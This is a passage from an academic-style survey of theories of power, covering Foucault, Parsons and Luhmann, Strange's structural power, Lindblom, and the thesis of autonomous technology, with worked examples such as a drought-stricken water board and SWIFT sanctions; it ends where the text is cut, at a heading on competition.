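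Foucault accepted that every society has power relations and that in modern societies the state increasingly controls them. His best reply is a distinction from a late interview, which Hendricks also includes. Power relations are ordinarily mobile, meaning that the people involved can adopt strategies that change them. In a *state of domination*, they are frozen, and one side can no longer reverse them. This distinction lets him say how a totalitarian state is different, but it also moves him closer to Walzer, since a government with an army is well placed to freeze power relations.

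Foucault's account is less clear about why domination is wrong. Fraser asked why, on that account, anyone should struggle against domination instead of submitting. Taylor made the related objection that Foucault's analyses "seem to bring evils to light", yet he resists the conclusion that overcoming those evils would promote a good (quoted in *Foucault's Ethics of Power*). According to Freyenhagen's *A minimum of domination* (2026), these critics wanted a common standard for separating acceptable from unacceptable forms of power, and a foundation for whatever values Foucault was relying on.

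Foucault preferred to begin with existing resistance, such as patients' opposition to psychiatrists or women's opposition to the power of men. These people don't need a theory of justice to know what they object to. But landlords resist tenants' rights too, so resistance alone can't settle which side to support. Allen partly concedes this point by turning to Habermas for the missing standards. Hayward and Lukes also conclude that Foucault's followers have yet to supply a coherent basis for criticism, although Hayward draws heavily on Foucault. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because Foucault offers a way to recognise domination but not a reason to oppose it.

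Foucault's own example of domination is conventional marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, so she had some power, but none of these stratagems could reverse her situation. A calculation of her empowerment would count each of them as long as it led to a distinguishable result, and the total might be high. A researcher would have to ask separately whether anything she could do would change the terms of the marriage in order to detect the domination.

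## Parsons and Luhmann on power as a circulating medium

Foucault denied that power is a fluid, but the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) argued in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963) that it circulates in politics much as money does in an economy. A banknote has almost no use in itself, but people accept it because they expect others to accept it from them. Parsons thought that people accept official orders for a similar reason, and he called both money and power *media*.

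In Parsons's scheme, a person who wants something from others can pay them, persuade them, appeal to their commitments, or hold them to an obligation under threat of punishment. He reserved the word "power" for the last of these. *U odbranu Parsonsovog shvatanja moći*, a Serbian defence of his theory, gives his definition of power as a "generalized capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations" within an organised group. "Generalized" means that power, like money, has many uses. A mayor's authority, for example, covers both road closures and dog licences. The members of the group must also regard the obligations as legitimate because they serve the group's goals. A robber's threat therefore doesn't count, or is only a borderline case, because the victim is complying with the robber's wish rather than a duty.

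Parsons argued that power depends on legitimacy as money depends on confidence. He compared coercion to the gold that banks once kept to reassure anyone who doubted their notes. A government that had to send police to collect every tax bill would be like a bank whose customers all insisted on gold.

### Why the total is not fixed

Parsons developed this theory in a dispute with the sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose book *The Power Elite* (1956) claimed that a small privileged class was gathering power in the United States. In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, Read (2012) recounts that Parsons replied that Mills treated power as *zero-sum*, so that whatever one group gains another must lose. Parsons accepted that people compete over power, as they do over wealth, but he thought a society also has to produce power before anyone can divide it.

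Banking shows how this could happen. Suppose savers deposit $100 and the bank lends out $90 of it. The savers can still withdraw their $100 on demand, and the borrowers have $90 to spend, so there is now $190 where there was $100. Parsons thought that voters make a similar deposit when they elect a government. They can withdraw their support at the next election, but in the meantime the government can commit the country to a dam or a health service that few of them specifically asked for. If the project works, the country can do something it couldn't do before.

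Credit can also shrink. In a *deflation* of power, people lose confidence in the authorities and do only what they are forced to do. The authorities then rely on coercion, which is scarce, so the total amount of power falls. In an *inflation* of power, leaders make more commitments and issue more orders than they can carry through, so each order has less effect. Inflation can lead to deflation, just as reckless lending by a bank can lead its customers to rush to withdraw their money.

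Much of an authority's power can rest on confidence. Suppose a county water board supplies 100 farms from one reservoir, and each farm has its own gate. During a drought, the board orders all 100 farmers to shut their gates at night. Its deputies can visit only ten farms a night, where they shut any open gate and fine the owner. The farmers are so short of water that each would leave his gate open if he had any chance of not being caught.

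A farmer who expects no more than ten refusals, including his own, knows that the deputies will reach him, so he shuts his gate. If all the farmers think this way, the board gets 100 gates shut without sending anyone out. But if they expect more than ten refusals, each has some chance of escaping, so they all refuse. The deputies shut ten gates and the water runs through the other ninety. The board has the same law, deputies and fines in both cases, and only the farmers' expectations of one another differ. Either expectation is self-confirming, so a rumour could move the county from full obedience to none.

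With heavier penalties, the board can keep farmers complying even when they expect more refusals. If a night's water is worth $50 and the fine is $100, a farmer who cares only about his average gain will refuse only if he expects more than thirty refusals, since his chance of a visit is then less than one in three.

These farmers obey only out of fear, which leaves out most of what interested Parsons. If 95 of them instead shut their gates because they accept the board's authority and want the reservoir to last until harvest, the deputies have to deter only five people, and no believable rumour could push the expected number of refusals above ten. Legitimacy therefore allows a small reserve of force to support many orders. If the farmers come to think the board is corrupt, the number who need deterring may pass ten well before anyone leaves a gate open.

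### Where money is a poor guide

Comparing power to money suggests that power can be added up in the same way. David Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), objected that power has no agreed unit. He imagined an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, in which each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to price everything in a single unit, such as gold, beads or dollars. They have no such unit for political power, so although they can count votes, soldiers and tanks, they have no accepted rate for exchanging votes for tanks.

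If everyone in the county can do more than before, the county's total power has grown, whatever the unit. If the board can do more but some farmers can do less, whether the total has grown depends on how we weigh the board's gain against the farmers' losses. So Parsons could show that power need not be zero-sum without being able to measure the total in most real cases.

Baldwin also thought that Parsons had confused a means with a relation. Money is a means of getting a seller to part with something, while purchasing power is the buyer's power over the seller. For Baldwin, the closest political equivalent of a banknote is a symbol of office. In a Western, people start to obey John Wayne once the townspeople pin a sheriff's badge on him. A stranger in a stolen police uniform can also get people to obey him for a while, just as a forger can spend false notes until someone checks them.

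The sociologist François Chazel had already made a more basic objection in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964). He argued that power is a concrete capacity based on command of force, and that it exists before any law recognises it. An army that conquers a province, for example, can rule it for years before the inhabitants regard its rule as legitimate. Parsons could reply that he had reserved the word "power" for something else, but his theory would then need another word for what the army has.

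### Luhmann and the outcome both sides want to avoid

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who had studied with Parsons at Harvard, kept the idea of power as a medium but dropped the requirement of shared goals. In *Trust and Power*, he treats power as a means of communication that carries decisions from one person to another. For example, when a manager decides that the shop will open on Sunday, a clerk plans her weekend around that decision as if it were a fact.

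The clerk has no particular reason to want what the manager wants, so her acceptance needs explaining. *Power (Macht)*, an entry in the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, explains it with an outcome that both want to avoid, which Luhmann called an *avoidance alternative*. If the clerk refuses, the manager can dismiss her. He would rather not, because he would have to find and train a replacement, but the clerk would suffer more. Both know this, so the manager doesn't need to mention dismissal.

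On this account, power fails when someone carries out the threat. The glossary's example is the United Nations ultimatum that gave Iraq until January 1991 to withdraw from Kuwait. Iraq stayed, and an American-led coalition drove its army out. For Luhmann, this showed that the ultimatum had no power, because Iraq had preferred war to obedience, although most people would call the coalition's action a display of power. Parades and flags keep the threat in view so that nobody has to carry it out.

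According to *How to conceptualise power* (2023), Luhmann also objected that theories like Dahl's, in which one person causes another to do something, treat the second person's future actions as if the past had already fixed them. It is also hard to rule out that the second person would have acted the same way for other reasons.

He held instead that power requires freedom on both sides and grows with it. The manager has more power if he can choose among many decisions and have any of them accepted. He also has more power if the clerk who accepts them could have done many other things. A warder who drags a prisoner across a yard controls only where the prisoner's body goes, and he has to do the work himself. Foucault's remark about the slave in chains makes a similar point, but Luhmann also explained how power can reach so far. Someone who obeys uses her own knowledge and effort to carry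 out a decision she didn't make, and she can pass it on to others. In Steinbeck's novel, a decision could pass in this way from the East through the bank to a man on a tractor, and each person along the way had something to lose by refusing.

The freedom involved may be slight. A driver whose children will go hungry if he turns down three dollars a day can refuse in Luhmann's sense, but he might not think of himself as free.

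### A society without a centre

Luhmann later described modern society as a set of *function systems*, including politics, the economy, law, science and education. Each deals with one kind of problem and has its own distinction for classifying events. Courts ask whether something is legal, scientists whether it is true, and firms whether it pays. Power is the medium of the political system, as money is of the economy. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* (2000), published after his death, the chapter on power is followed by one on the "operative closure" of politics, the idea that political decisions arise only from other political decisions. Outside events matter to politics only once people in politics turn them into political issues.

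None of these systems is at the top or the centre of society. Parliament can change a tax, but a firm will treat the tax as one more cost, and a court will ask whether the statute is valid. Luhmann placed human beings outside society, which in his theory consists only of communications. Communication requires people, but no person or group directs society as a whole. If he was right, nobody could seize control of it, because no position has ever given anyone that control.

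Luhmann debated this with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf at a German political science congress in 1988. Luhmann argued that steering means reducing the difference between how something is and how it ought to be, and that each system can do this only for itself. Suppose a government pays firms $5,000 for every apprentice they take on. Each firm works out whether an apprentice is now worth hiring, and some claim the money for apprentices they would have hired anyway. Luhmann accepted that such a policy has effects, perhaps large ones, but denied that the government is steering the economy.

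Scharpf answered that ministries, firms, trade unions and central banks act, not systems. A large organisation usually has to deal with law, money and politics at once. Whether these organisations can agree on a policy and carry it out depends on their interests and on the institutions in which they bargain. Scharpf had compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany handled the economic crisis of the 1970s. All four faced the same rise in oil prices, but their records on unemployment and inflation differed greatly. He attributed much of the difference to how well governments, central banks and unions coordinated their decisions.

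This comparison is good evidence that political choices can affect an economy in predictable ways, though four countries are too few to settle how often. It doesn't refute Luhmann, because he allowed for effects, but it shows how much his conclusion depends on a strict definition of steering. Most people would say that a rider steers a horse, even though the rider never moves its legs and the horse responds to the reins in its own way. Luhmann's argument is more convincing as a warning that a law has effects only through other people's calculations. A later section covers how much a regulator would need to know to allow for those calculations.

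Ministers who would rather not try to change the economy can also use Luhmann's claim that nobody is in control as an excuse, as people can with other claims of this kind.

### Who benefits, and who has to give reasons

Suppose the water board's members own large orchards downstream, and they order the small farms to shut their gates every night but the orchards only on Sundays. Everyone obeys, and the reservoir lasts until harvest. Parsons would count this as an increase in power, because the county's farmers achieved something together that they could not have achieved separately. But we can't tell from that increase that one group made the rules and another bore most of the burden.

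The sociologist Anthony Giddens raised this kind of objection in *‘Power’ in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He thought that Parsons was at least as one-sided as the theorists he wanted to replace, because Parsons concentrated on what power achieves for the group and lost sight of the people it is exercised over. Parsons also largely took agreement on values for granted, whereas Giddens wanted to know how people come to agree and why they continue to. For example, the small farmers may think the rota is fair because the board runs the only newspaper in the county.

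Read makes related criticisms, arguing that Parsons doesn't explain how more power for the system becomes more power for the people in it, and that his theory gives no way to distinguish a shared goal from the goal of a privileged group that claims to speak for everyone. Read finds that Luhmann improved on Parsons in some respects but left the same gap.

In Parsons's defence, none of this requires power to be zero-sum. He acknowledged that people compete over how power is divided, and a theory can describe both the total and its division. Read cites Mark Haugaard's example of elections. The losers accept defeat because the rules leave them able to win next time, so both sides keep more capacity than if they fought. Read adds that this works only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. That condition concerns particular groups, which suggests that Giddens was right about what Parsons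 left out, even if the total amount of power can vary.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), objected to the basic comparison between power and money. In an ideal exchange, a buyer and a seller can each judge whether the deal suits them, and neither owes the other an explanation. A farmer can accept a banknote even from a man he despises. Someone who receives an order is at a disadvantage from the start, because the person giving it can punish him. According to Habermas, he will accept this as legitimate only if the order serves goals that he shares, or could come to share, and he may ask for reasons.

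Parsons had already included legitimacy in his definition of power. He and Habermas disagree over whether legitimacy is like confidence in a currency. A saver needs only to believe that the bank will pay, but the farmer can believe that everyone will obey the board and still think it has no right to give orders.

Luhmann answered that people rarely ask for reasons. *Power (Macht)* explains that in modern states they don't need to, because law separates legitimate orders from illegitimate ones. Someone who loses a court case or an election usually accepts the result because the procedure was followed, whether or not the reasons convinced him. This plausibly describes most days in a stable country, but it is less helpful in explaining why people sometimes stop obeying a legal order. The contrast with money is also less sharp than Habermas makes it. Steinbeck's driver didn't accept his wage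 as an equal party to a bargain, and people demand reasons for rents, wages and interest rates.

### Obedience as an input

Power has no fixed total under the formal measures, as in Parsons's account, because a researcher calculates each agent's figure separately. The measures also have a unit, the bit, although adding up different people's bits assumes that a bit is worth the same to each of them.

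The water board's empowerment is easy to calculate for a single night. Suppose that farmers leave their gates open unless ordered to shut them, and that the board can see every gate in the morning. If everyone obeys, the board can produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of open and shut gates by choosing which farms to order, so its empowerment is 100 bits. If nobody obeys, it can only choose up to ten gates for its deputies to shut, so its empowerment is about 44 bits.

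The farmers' empowerment moves the other way. Suppose the board has ordered every gate shut and a farmer cares only whether his own is shut in the morning. While everyone else obeys, his empowerment is 0 bits, because the deputies will shut the gate if he doesn't. When everyone else refuses, an open gate has a 90 per cent chance of staying open, and his empowerment is 0.76 bits. But over a longer horizon he loses too if the reservoir is empty by August, because an open gate then brings him no more water than a shut one.

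These figures accurately describe the results of obedience and refusal, but the modeller has to decide whether the farmers obey before calculating them, and Parsons and Luhmann were trying to explain that obedience. A more elaborate model doesn't remove this difficulty. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for a person's expectations of other people, but someone still has to supply them. A modeller could instead assume that each farmer makes the best choice given what the others do. For the desperate farmers, that assumption is consistent with everyone in the county obeying and with nobody obeying, so it doesn't predict which will happen. Legitimacy, law and visible symbols of force have been proposed to explain why people settle on obedience.

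The omission matters most when an authority is close to losing its power. On the night before a collapse, all 100 gates are shut, and a modeller who assumes that the farmers will keep obeying credits the board with 100 bits, as in its safest year. To get a warning, someone would have to ask the farmers how many of their neighbours they expected to refuse.

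## Structural power over the rules of the world economy

The farmers could obey the water board or refuse, but none of them had chosen the law that gave the board the reservoir. In *States and Markets* (1988), the British political economist Susan Strange argued that power over arrangements of this kind was increasingly important in the world economy. She called it *structural power*, which "confers the power to decide how things shall be done". *Relational power* is "power over" in Dahl's sense. Germany used it in 1940 to make neutral Sweden let German troops cross Swedish territory.

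Someone with structural power changes the choices open to other people without pressing them to make a particular one. When parents promise their son a bicycle if he studies hard, he can still go out to play, but their control of the family budget makes studying more attractive. Similarly, American traders sold grain through futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for delivery later, and even the Soviet Union had to accept this practice when it bought grain.

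In another of Strange's examples, a man may have power over a woman because he can knock her down. But in a society that gives men higher status, more legal rights and control of the family's money, he may not even need to threaten her. Strange called this structural power, as she did the parents' power over their son, although the parents set the terms of their son's choice and this man probably did nothing to create the arrangements that favour him.

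She argued that people have structural power if they can protect or threaten others' security, decide what gets produced and how, control credit, or control access to knowledge. She pictured these four sources of power as the faces of a pyramid, each holding up the other three, because she rejected both the Marxist view that production comes first and the view that military force always decides. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, the big oil companies knew how to find and sell oil, and they paid royalties so large that most oil-producing governments could not afford to expel them. Those governments partly challenged the companies only after learning the business and using the royalties to build up their own finances.

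*Strangely inspired*, a recent attempt to revive this framework, argues that it is useful for showing how the structures interact. But Strange warned that sorting facts into new categories does not explain them, and the same applies to her four structures, which a researcher can use to decide where to look for power but not to predict who will win.

### The dollar and the payment network

Susan Strange thought that finance was the kind of structural power Marxists understood least, because they supposed that investors must first save up profits. Banks can create credit, so whoever is trusted to create it can decide which projects go ahead. After the Second World War, European countries needed food and machinery that they could not pay for. The United States could supply both and lend dollars that everyone would accept, which gave it great influence over the countries that received its aid.

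The United States could also change the rules. Foreign governments had accumulated dollars partly because it promised to exchange them for gold at $35 an ounce. In August 1971, President Nixon suspended that promise without consulting those governments. Within two years the major currencies no longer had fixed exchange rates, and other governments had to manage their economies under a system they had not chosen.

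American decisions could also affect other countries unintentionally. From late 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates to stop inflation at home. Many Latin American governments had borrowed dollars at rates that moved with American ones. On a debt of $10 billion, a rise from 8 to 16 per cent would have increased annual interest from $800 million to $1.6 billion. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not keep up its payments. Falling oil prices and its own heavy borrowing had also contributed, but Mexico had no control over American interest rates.

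Strange rejected the common belief of the 1980s that the United States had lost its dominance, arguing that it had only changed its mind about how to use its power. The financial crisis of 2008 offers some support for her view. *Susan Strange and the Future of Global Political Economy* (2016), a collection edited by Randall Germain, points out that the United States acted as lender of last resort to other countries and that there was no dollar crisis. The Federal Reserve offered dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, and those that borrowed passed the money on to their own commercial banks. The Federal Reserve could choose which central banks to help, and no other institution could have supplied dollars on that scale.

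In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied how governments use such a position against their enemies. Their main financial case is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks founded it in 1973 to replace telex messages, which were slow and insecure. Each new member made it more useful to the next, until a bank outside it could hardly do international business. Farrell and Newman argue that networks often grow this way around a few *hubs*, the points through which most traffic passes, without anyone planning to use the hubs against an enemy.

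A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic through it or cut users off from it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist finance. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, the European Union ordered SWIFT to stop serving Iranian banks under sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected about thirty. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement and again demanded that SWIFT exclude Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended a number of them, although European governments opposed the American sanctions.

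This is good evidence that states use hubs deliberately. The 2018 episode also helps identify which state had the power, because the United States got its way against European wishes. It is weaker evidence that cutting off banks makes a government change its policy. The European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate. Using a hub as a weapon gives other countries a reason to build their own, as Russia and China have done with payment systems.

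### Authority that nobody took up

In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), Strange argued that national governments had been losing authority over their economies. Some of it had passed from weak states to strong ones and some to firms and other private bodies. But she thought that governments had also lost some authority that no one else gained.

Most of Strange's detailed examples are of authority that somebody did take up. They include insurers, large accountancy firms, cartels and organised crime. According to *The Retreat of the State*, the head of a mafia family mostly exercises relational power, whereas bankers and insurers mostly exercise structural power. An insurer that stops covering houses on a flood plain, for instance, can affect where people build as much as a planning office can.

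Authority is more likely to have vanished where nobody performs a task. In *The Erosion of the State*, Strange argued that increasingly no political authority could govern cross-border markets. She also thought that firms had a profit motive to use up natural resources and that hardly anyone had the power to stop them. Exchange rates are another plausible case. Once governments let their currencies float, thousands of traders moved the rate each day, but an ordinary trader could not set it.

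Strange's definition of authority makes it harder to defend the claim that authority has vanished. She held that someone exercises authority whenever they change the choices open to others. By that standard the traders exercise it too, in tiny amounts, so authority has scattered rather than vanished. Only the ability to choose a result and bring it about has disappeared, and even that may just be unused. Several European governments that could not separately keep their exchange rates steady eliminated the rates between them by adopting the euro in 1999. And if the United States had changed its mind about how to use its power, as Strange argued in 1988, part of the gap in authority may have been an American choice. To show that authority has vanished, a researcher would have to show that no government or feasible group of governments could take it up again and bear the consequences.

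### Punishment without a punisher

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how governments could lose room to act without any rival gaining it. He observed that many reforms bring their own punishment. Suppose a government proposes strict limits on river pollution. Each firm works out what the limits would cost, and some postpone new factories. Unemployment rises and voters blame the government, which then withdraws the proposal. A government that expects this reaction may never propose the limits at all.

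Each owner only has to look after their own business. They need not meet, make threats or even oppose clean rivers. Lindblom thought this made markets unusually effective at preventing change, because the owners' response needs no organiser, whereas a conspiracy can collapse. He added that people come to treat the market as fixed and to judge every policy by how the market will react.

Lindblom's argument explains why a government might give way when nobody has lobbied it, but the threat of lost investment varies in strength. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), point out that American firms could leave one state for another much more easily than they could leave the country. When the federal government took over more of social policy during the 1930s, the threat weakened, and Congress passed reforms that individual states had avoided. The constraint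 Lindblom described therefore depends partly on which level of government makes the rules, and politicians can change that. Competitive pressure to adopt AI, covered in a later section, raises a similar question about who could change the terms of competition.

### Four types of power

Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall, in *Power in International Politics* (2005), sorted such cases with two distinctions. One is whether power works through *interaction*, in which actors who already exist affect one another, or through *constitution*, in which a social relation makes the actors what they are. The other is whether the connection between them is direct or diffuse, as when it runs through an institution or across a long distance. The two distinctions produce four types:

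| | Direct connection | Diffuse connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** | *Compulsory power*: Germany and Sweden in 1940; the order to cut off Iran's banks | *Institutional power*: grain futures; American interest rates and Mexico; Lindblom's investors |
| **Constitution** | *Structural power*: employer and employee, each of whom has that position only because of the other | *Productive power*: the medical categories that, for Foucault, created new types of person |

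Most of what Strange called structural power is institutional power in Barnett and Duvall's terms. They kept the word "structural" for relations such as that between employers and workers, which give each side different abilities and often different ideas of its own interests. Some cases fit more than one category. Lindblom's investors affect the government through the market, but they can do so only because the economy divides people into those who decide on investment and those who need the jobs.

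The table doesn't distinguish cases with an identifiable decision-maker from cases without one. It puts American interest rates, for which a committee in Washington set a target, in the same cell as Lindblom's investors, who punished the reforming government without any collective decision to do so.

Stefano Guzzini had raised this problem in *Structural Power* (1993). He found that writers used "structural power" for at least three things: deliberately shaping the rules, affecting others unintentionally, and the impersonal way a system favours some people over others. He proposed keeping "power" for what agents can do and using "governance" for the impersonal effects of shared practices and rules. Analysts should study both but should not treat governance as something an agent holds. If "power" covers everything that affects an outcome, learning that power caused it tells us very little.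 It is also easy to assume that someone who benefits from a system controls it, though a man can be favoured by his society without controlling it.

Guzzini's objection is convincing, but his distinction differs from the one between intended and unintended effects. The Federal Reserve didn't intend to harm Mexico, but it could have set its target lower, so its effect on Mexico belongs with what agents can do. A useful test is whether a different choice by one identifiable person or group would have changed the result. Lindblom's case fails that test, since the punishment would have been nearly the same if any single firm had gone ahead with its factory. Whether each firm still bears some responsibility is a separate question, discussed in a later section.

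### Adding a stage in which someone chooses the rules

The formal measures take the transition probabilities as given, but someone with structural power can change them. A modeller can represent this by adding an earlier stage in which one agent chooses the rules that the others will act under.

Suppose an exporter with access to a payment network can sell a cargo to any of eight buyers abroad, but without access can sell only to two neighbouring ones. Her empowerment is 3 bits with access and 1 bit without it. Before she chooses a buyer, an official decides whether to connect her to the network. If she then picks one of the available buyers at random, and the official can observe only where the cargo ends up, the official's empowerment is about 0.56 bits. It is low because the official doesn't choose the buyer, and a cargo that goes to a neighbour could have gone there with or without access.

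The official's empowerment therefore misses most of what Strange had in mind, which was control over someone else's range of choices. A researcher could record that control separately as the difference the official can make to the exporter's empowerment, which is 2 bits in this case. That comparison still uses agent-indexed measures, but it requires two agents and a list of the rules that one could impose on the other.

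Lindblom's case has no such official. Suppose the government can pass the pollution limits or drop them, and the limits always lead to job losses. Its empowerment is 1 bit because it can produce two distinguishable results, and it would also be 1 bit if investors didn't react. Its goal-attainment power is lower when they do react, provided the modeller lists clean rivers with full employment as a goal, because the reaction makes that goal unreachable. No single firm can noticeably affect whether the reform survives. A modeller could fill the earlier stage with a random draw of how investors react. The calculation would then show what the government has lost without attributing the loss to any agent.

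A modeller may leave out the choice of rules even when someone could make it. In 1980, a model of international payments would probably have treated SWIFT as a neutral part of the environment and given the US Treasury no way to cut a country's banks off from it. The banks had already joined SWIFT by the time the Treasury learned to use it this way.

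## The thesis that technology has become autonomous

Banks joined SWIFT for convenience and ended up hardly able to do without it. The thesis of *autonomous technology* holds that much of modern life has become dependent in the same way, and that technical systems now follow a course no human being directs. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner collected versions of the thesis from physicists, economists and novelists. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, gave another version when he warned the Nuremberg court about "unleashed technology and science", though he had an obvious motive for blaming machines.

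People who hold this thesis often treat three claims as one: that technology develops by a logic of its own, that society has to adapt to it, and that nobody controls the result. Some of these can be true when others are false. If a minister orders every household to install a particular electricity meter, people have to adapt to a device that an identifiable person chose. Nobody controls a traffic jam, but it isn't the result of cars developing by a logic of their own.

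*Technological determinism* is the usual name for the view that technology drives social change. According to Winner, its strongest form holds that a society's technical base shapes everything else in that society and that new technology is the most important source of change. He thought this was impossible to prove, because no one can separate the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets and law, which also influence what people invent. But even if strong determinism is false, people could still lose control of the result.

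### Ellul on technique

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Technological Society* (1954). By *technique* he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient way to get a result, so the word covers advertising campaigns and filing systems as well as machines. He argued that someone who picks the more efficient of two methods isn't really choosing, since a machine could make the same comparison. In one of his examples, engineers found that separate electricity networks cost more to run and made it harder to lay out the lines, so they called for the networks to be joined.

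But efficiency depends on what people count. An engineer can say which of two power stations is more efficient only after someone has decided whether smoke counts against a station. Ellul answered that people still talk about happiness and justice but no longer know what they mean by them, so only measurable results affect decisions. That may be true of many offices, but then the autonomy of technique depends on how people judge methods, which they can change.

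Ellul also wrote that there can be "no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy", which Winner read as a one-for-one exchange in which technique has gained whatever people have lost. It is hard to see what an assembly line or a filing system could gain, since neither has aims to pursue. Winner's own account is more useful here because it explains how people could lose control without anything else acquiring it.

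### Drift, operating needs and reverse adaptation

Winner used *technological drift* for a process in which people choose each new device without choosing the changes that follow. He took an example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips, and herders soon saw that they could use snowmobiles to round up their reindeer in a single operation. They stopped staying close to the herds in winter, and the tame animals went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. The herders also needed cash to buy and maintain the machines. Many families sold their animals and gave up herding, and what had been a roughly equal society quickly became unequal.

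The herders chose faster roundups, and inequality followed without anyone choosing it. This alone doesn't show that they had lost control, because people who dislike a result can sometimes reverse it. Winner also admitted that people could have foreseen and prevented many supposedly unintended effects, such as rising noise in cities, which means they had some control over those effects.

Drift becomes harder to reverse once people depend on a technology, because they then have to supply whatever it needs. Cars need factories, mechanics, fuel and roads. Heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts, which nobody had needed before. A town that has connected its hospitals and water pumps to the electricity supply has to keep generating electricity, whether or not anyone consulted its citizens about the original plan. Winner called this pressure the *technological imperative*.

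In *reverse adaptation*, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA looked for new missions that would keep its staff and equipment together. Power companies advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis. Teachers concentrated on college entrance tests that pupils answered by making pencil marks in boxes, which a computer could mark. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that pupils would not learn to write if the tests didn't require it.

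NASA and the power companies were identifiable organisations pursuing their own interests, so their behaviour is evidence of hidden or poorly supervised power. The school case is closer to dispersed power, because nobody involved seems to have wanted pupils to write badly, yet each teacher had a good reason to spend the lesson on something else.

### Does it matter who is in charge?

These mechanisms suggest how control could disappear without anyone taking it. People adopt a technology for local reasons, without seeing where it will lead. They come to depend on it, so they must meet its operating requirements. Its managers and users adjust their aims to fit it. Replacing the people in charge then no longer changes the result, because their successors face the same requirements and make much the same decisions.

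The evidence for dependence is strong, but people can often meet a need in more than one way. After the oil price rise of 1973, France and Denmark both wanted electricity that didn't depend on imported oil. France built dozens of nuclear reactors, but the Danish parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985.

Reverse adaptation also fails quite often. NASA's share of American federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975, despite the missions it proposed. Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, although the aircraft industry wanted to build it.

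The argument depends most on the claim that it hardly matters who is in charge. Winner supported this claim with the case of Lenin. In 1918 Lenin wanted Soviet factories to adopt the methods of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had studied workers' movements to eliminate wasted effort. Lenin considered Taylor's system brutal as capitalists used it, but he thought it a great scientific achievement. The revolutionaries had promised workers control over the economy, but that goal had to wait while the factories were reorganised along American lines.

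This shows that a change of rulers, even a violent one, can leave the organisation of work much as it was. But Lenin's government was also fighting to survive and urgently needed to produce more. Its enemies may have limited its choices more than its machinery did. Winner suggested testing his theory by finding out how much of the federal budget fitted it, but he didn't do so. His examples therefore show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

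A leader can also be wrong about having no choice. On 1 August 1914, after Germany had begun to mobilise against France and Russia, Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke refused, saying the plan had taken a year to prepare and could not be altered. A single army corps needed 140 trains for its men, horses and guns, and another 140 for its supplies. Yet Winner acknowledged evidence, reported by the historian Barbara Tuchman, that the army could have halted the plan. If she was right, the Kaiser lost control because he believed Moltke, who understood the timetable.

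### Bicycles and missiles

Sociologists who study the *social construction of technology* look for the people behind developments that seem inevitable. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), used the bicycle as an example. The high-wheeled machine of the 1870s, which in hindsight looks like a crude first attempt at the modern one, appealed to athletic young men partly because it was difficult and dangerous to ride. Many women and older men wanted something safer. Inventors offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't regard vibration as a problem, laughed at the new tyres until riders who used them began to win.

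Donald MacKenzie examined a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. American missiles became so much more accurate over the decades that the trend looked like a natural feature of the technology. MacKenzie traced it to particular laboratories and military offices. Air force planners who wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos needed great accuracy, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was keen to supply it. The navy's first submarine missiles were meant for cities, so its planners accepted less accuracy. Airlines used related equipment to navigate, but once it was accurate enough, they wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable rather than more accurate.

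MacKenzie argued that such a trend can continue because people expect it to. Engineers work on improvements that they think rivals will soon make, and officials pay for them for the same reason. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a similar point from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. They hold that even if technology does not drive history, the belief that it does has real consequences when influential people share it.

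These histories are strong evidence against the claim that technology develops by its own logic, but weaker evidence that someone controls the result. Historians can identify the racing cyclists, tyre makers and nervous beginners who influenced the bicycle, but none of them decided what it would become. A small number of officials and engineers had far more say over missile accuracy, and "autonomous technology" would be a poor description of their work. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) welcomed this kind of research but warned that, taken literally, it suggests that technical things don't matter at all.

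*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual AI scenarios as deterministic and cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may or may not go through. The comparison works well for a household deciding whether to buy a bicycle, but less well for a country whose neighbour has already gained a military advantage by adopting a new technology.

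### Competition and the gun in Japan

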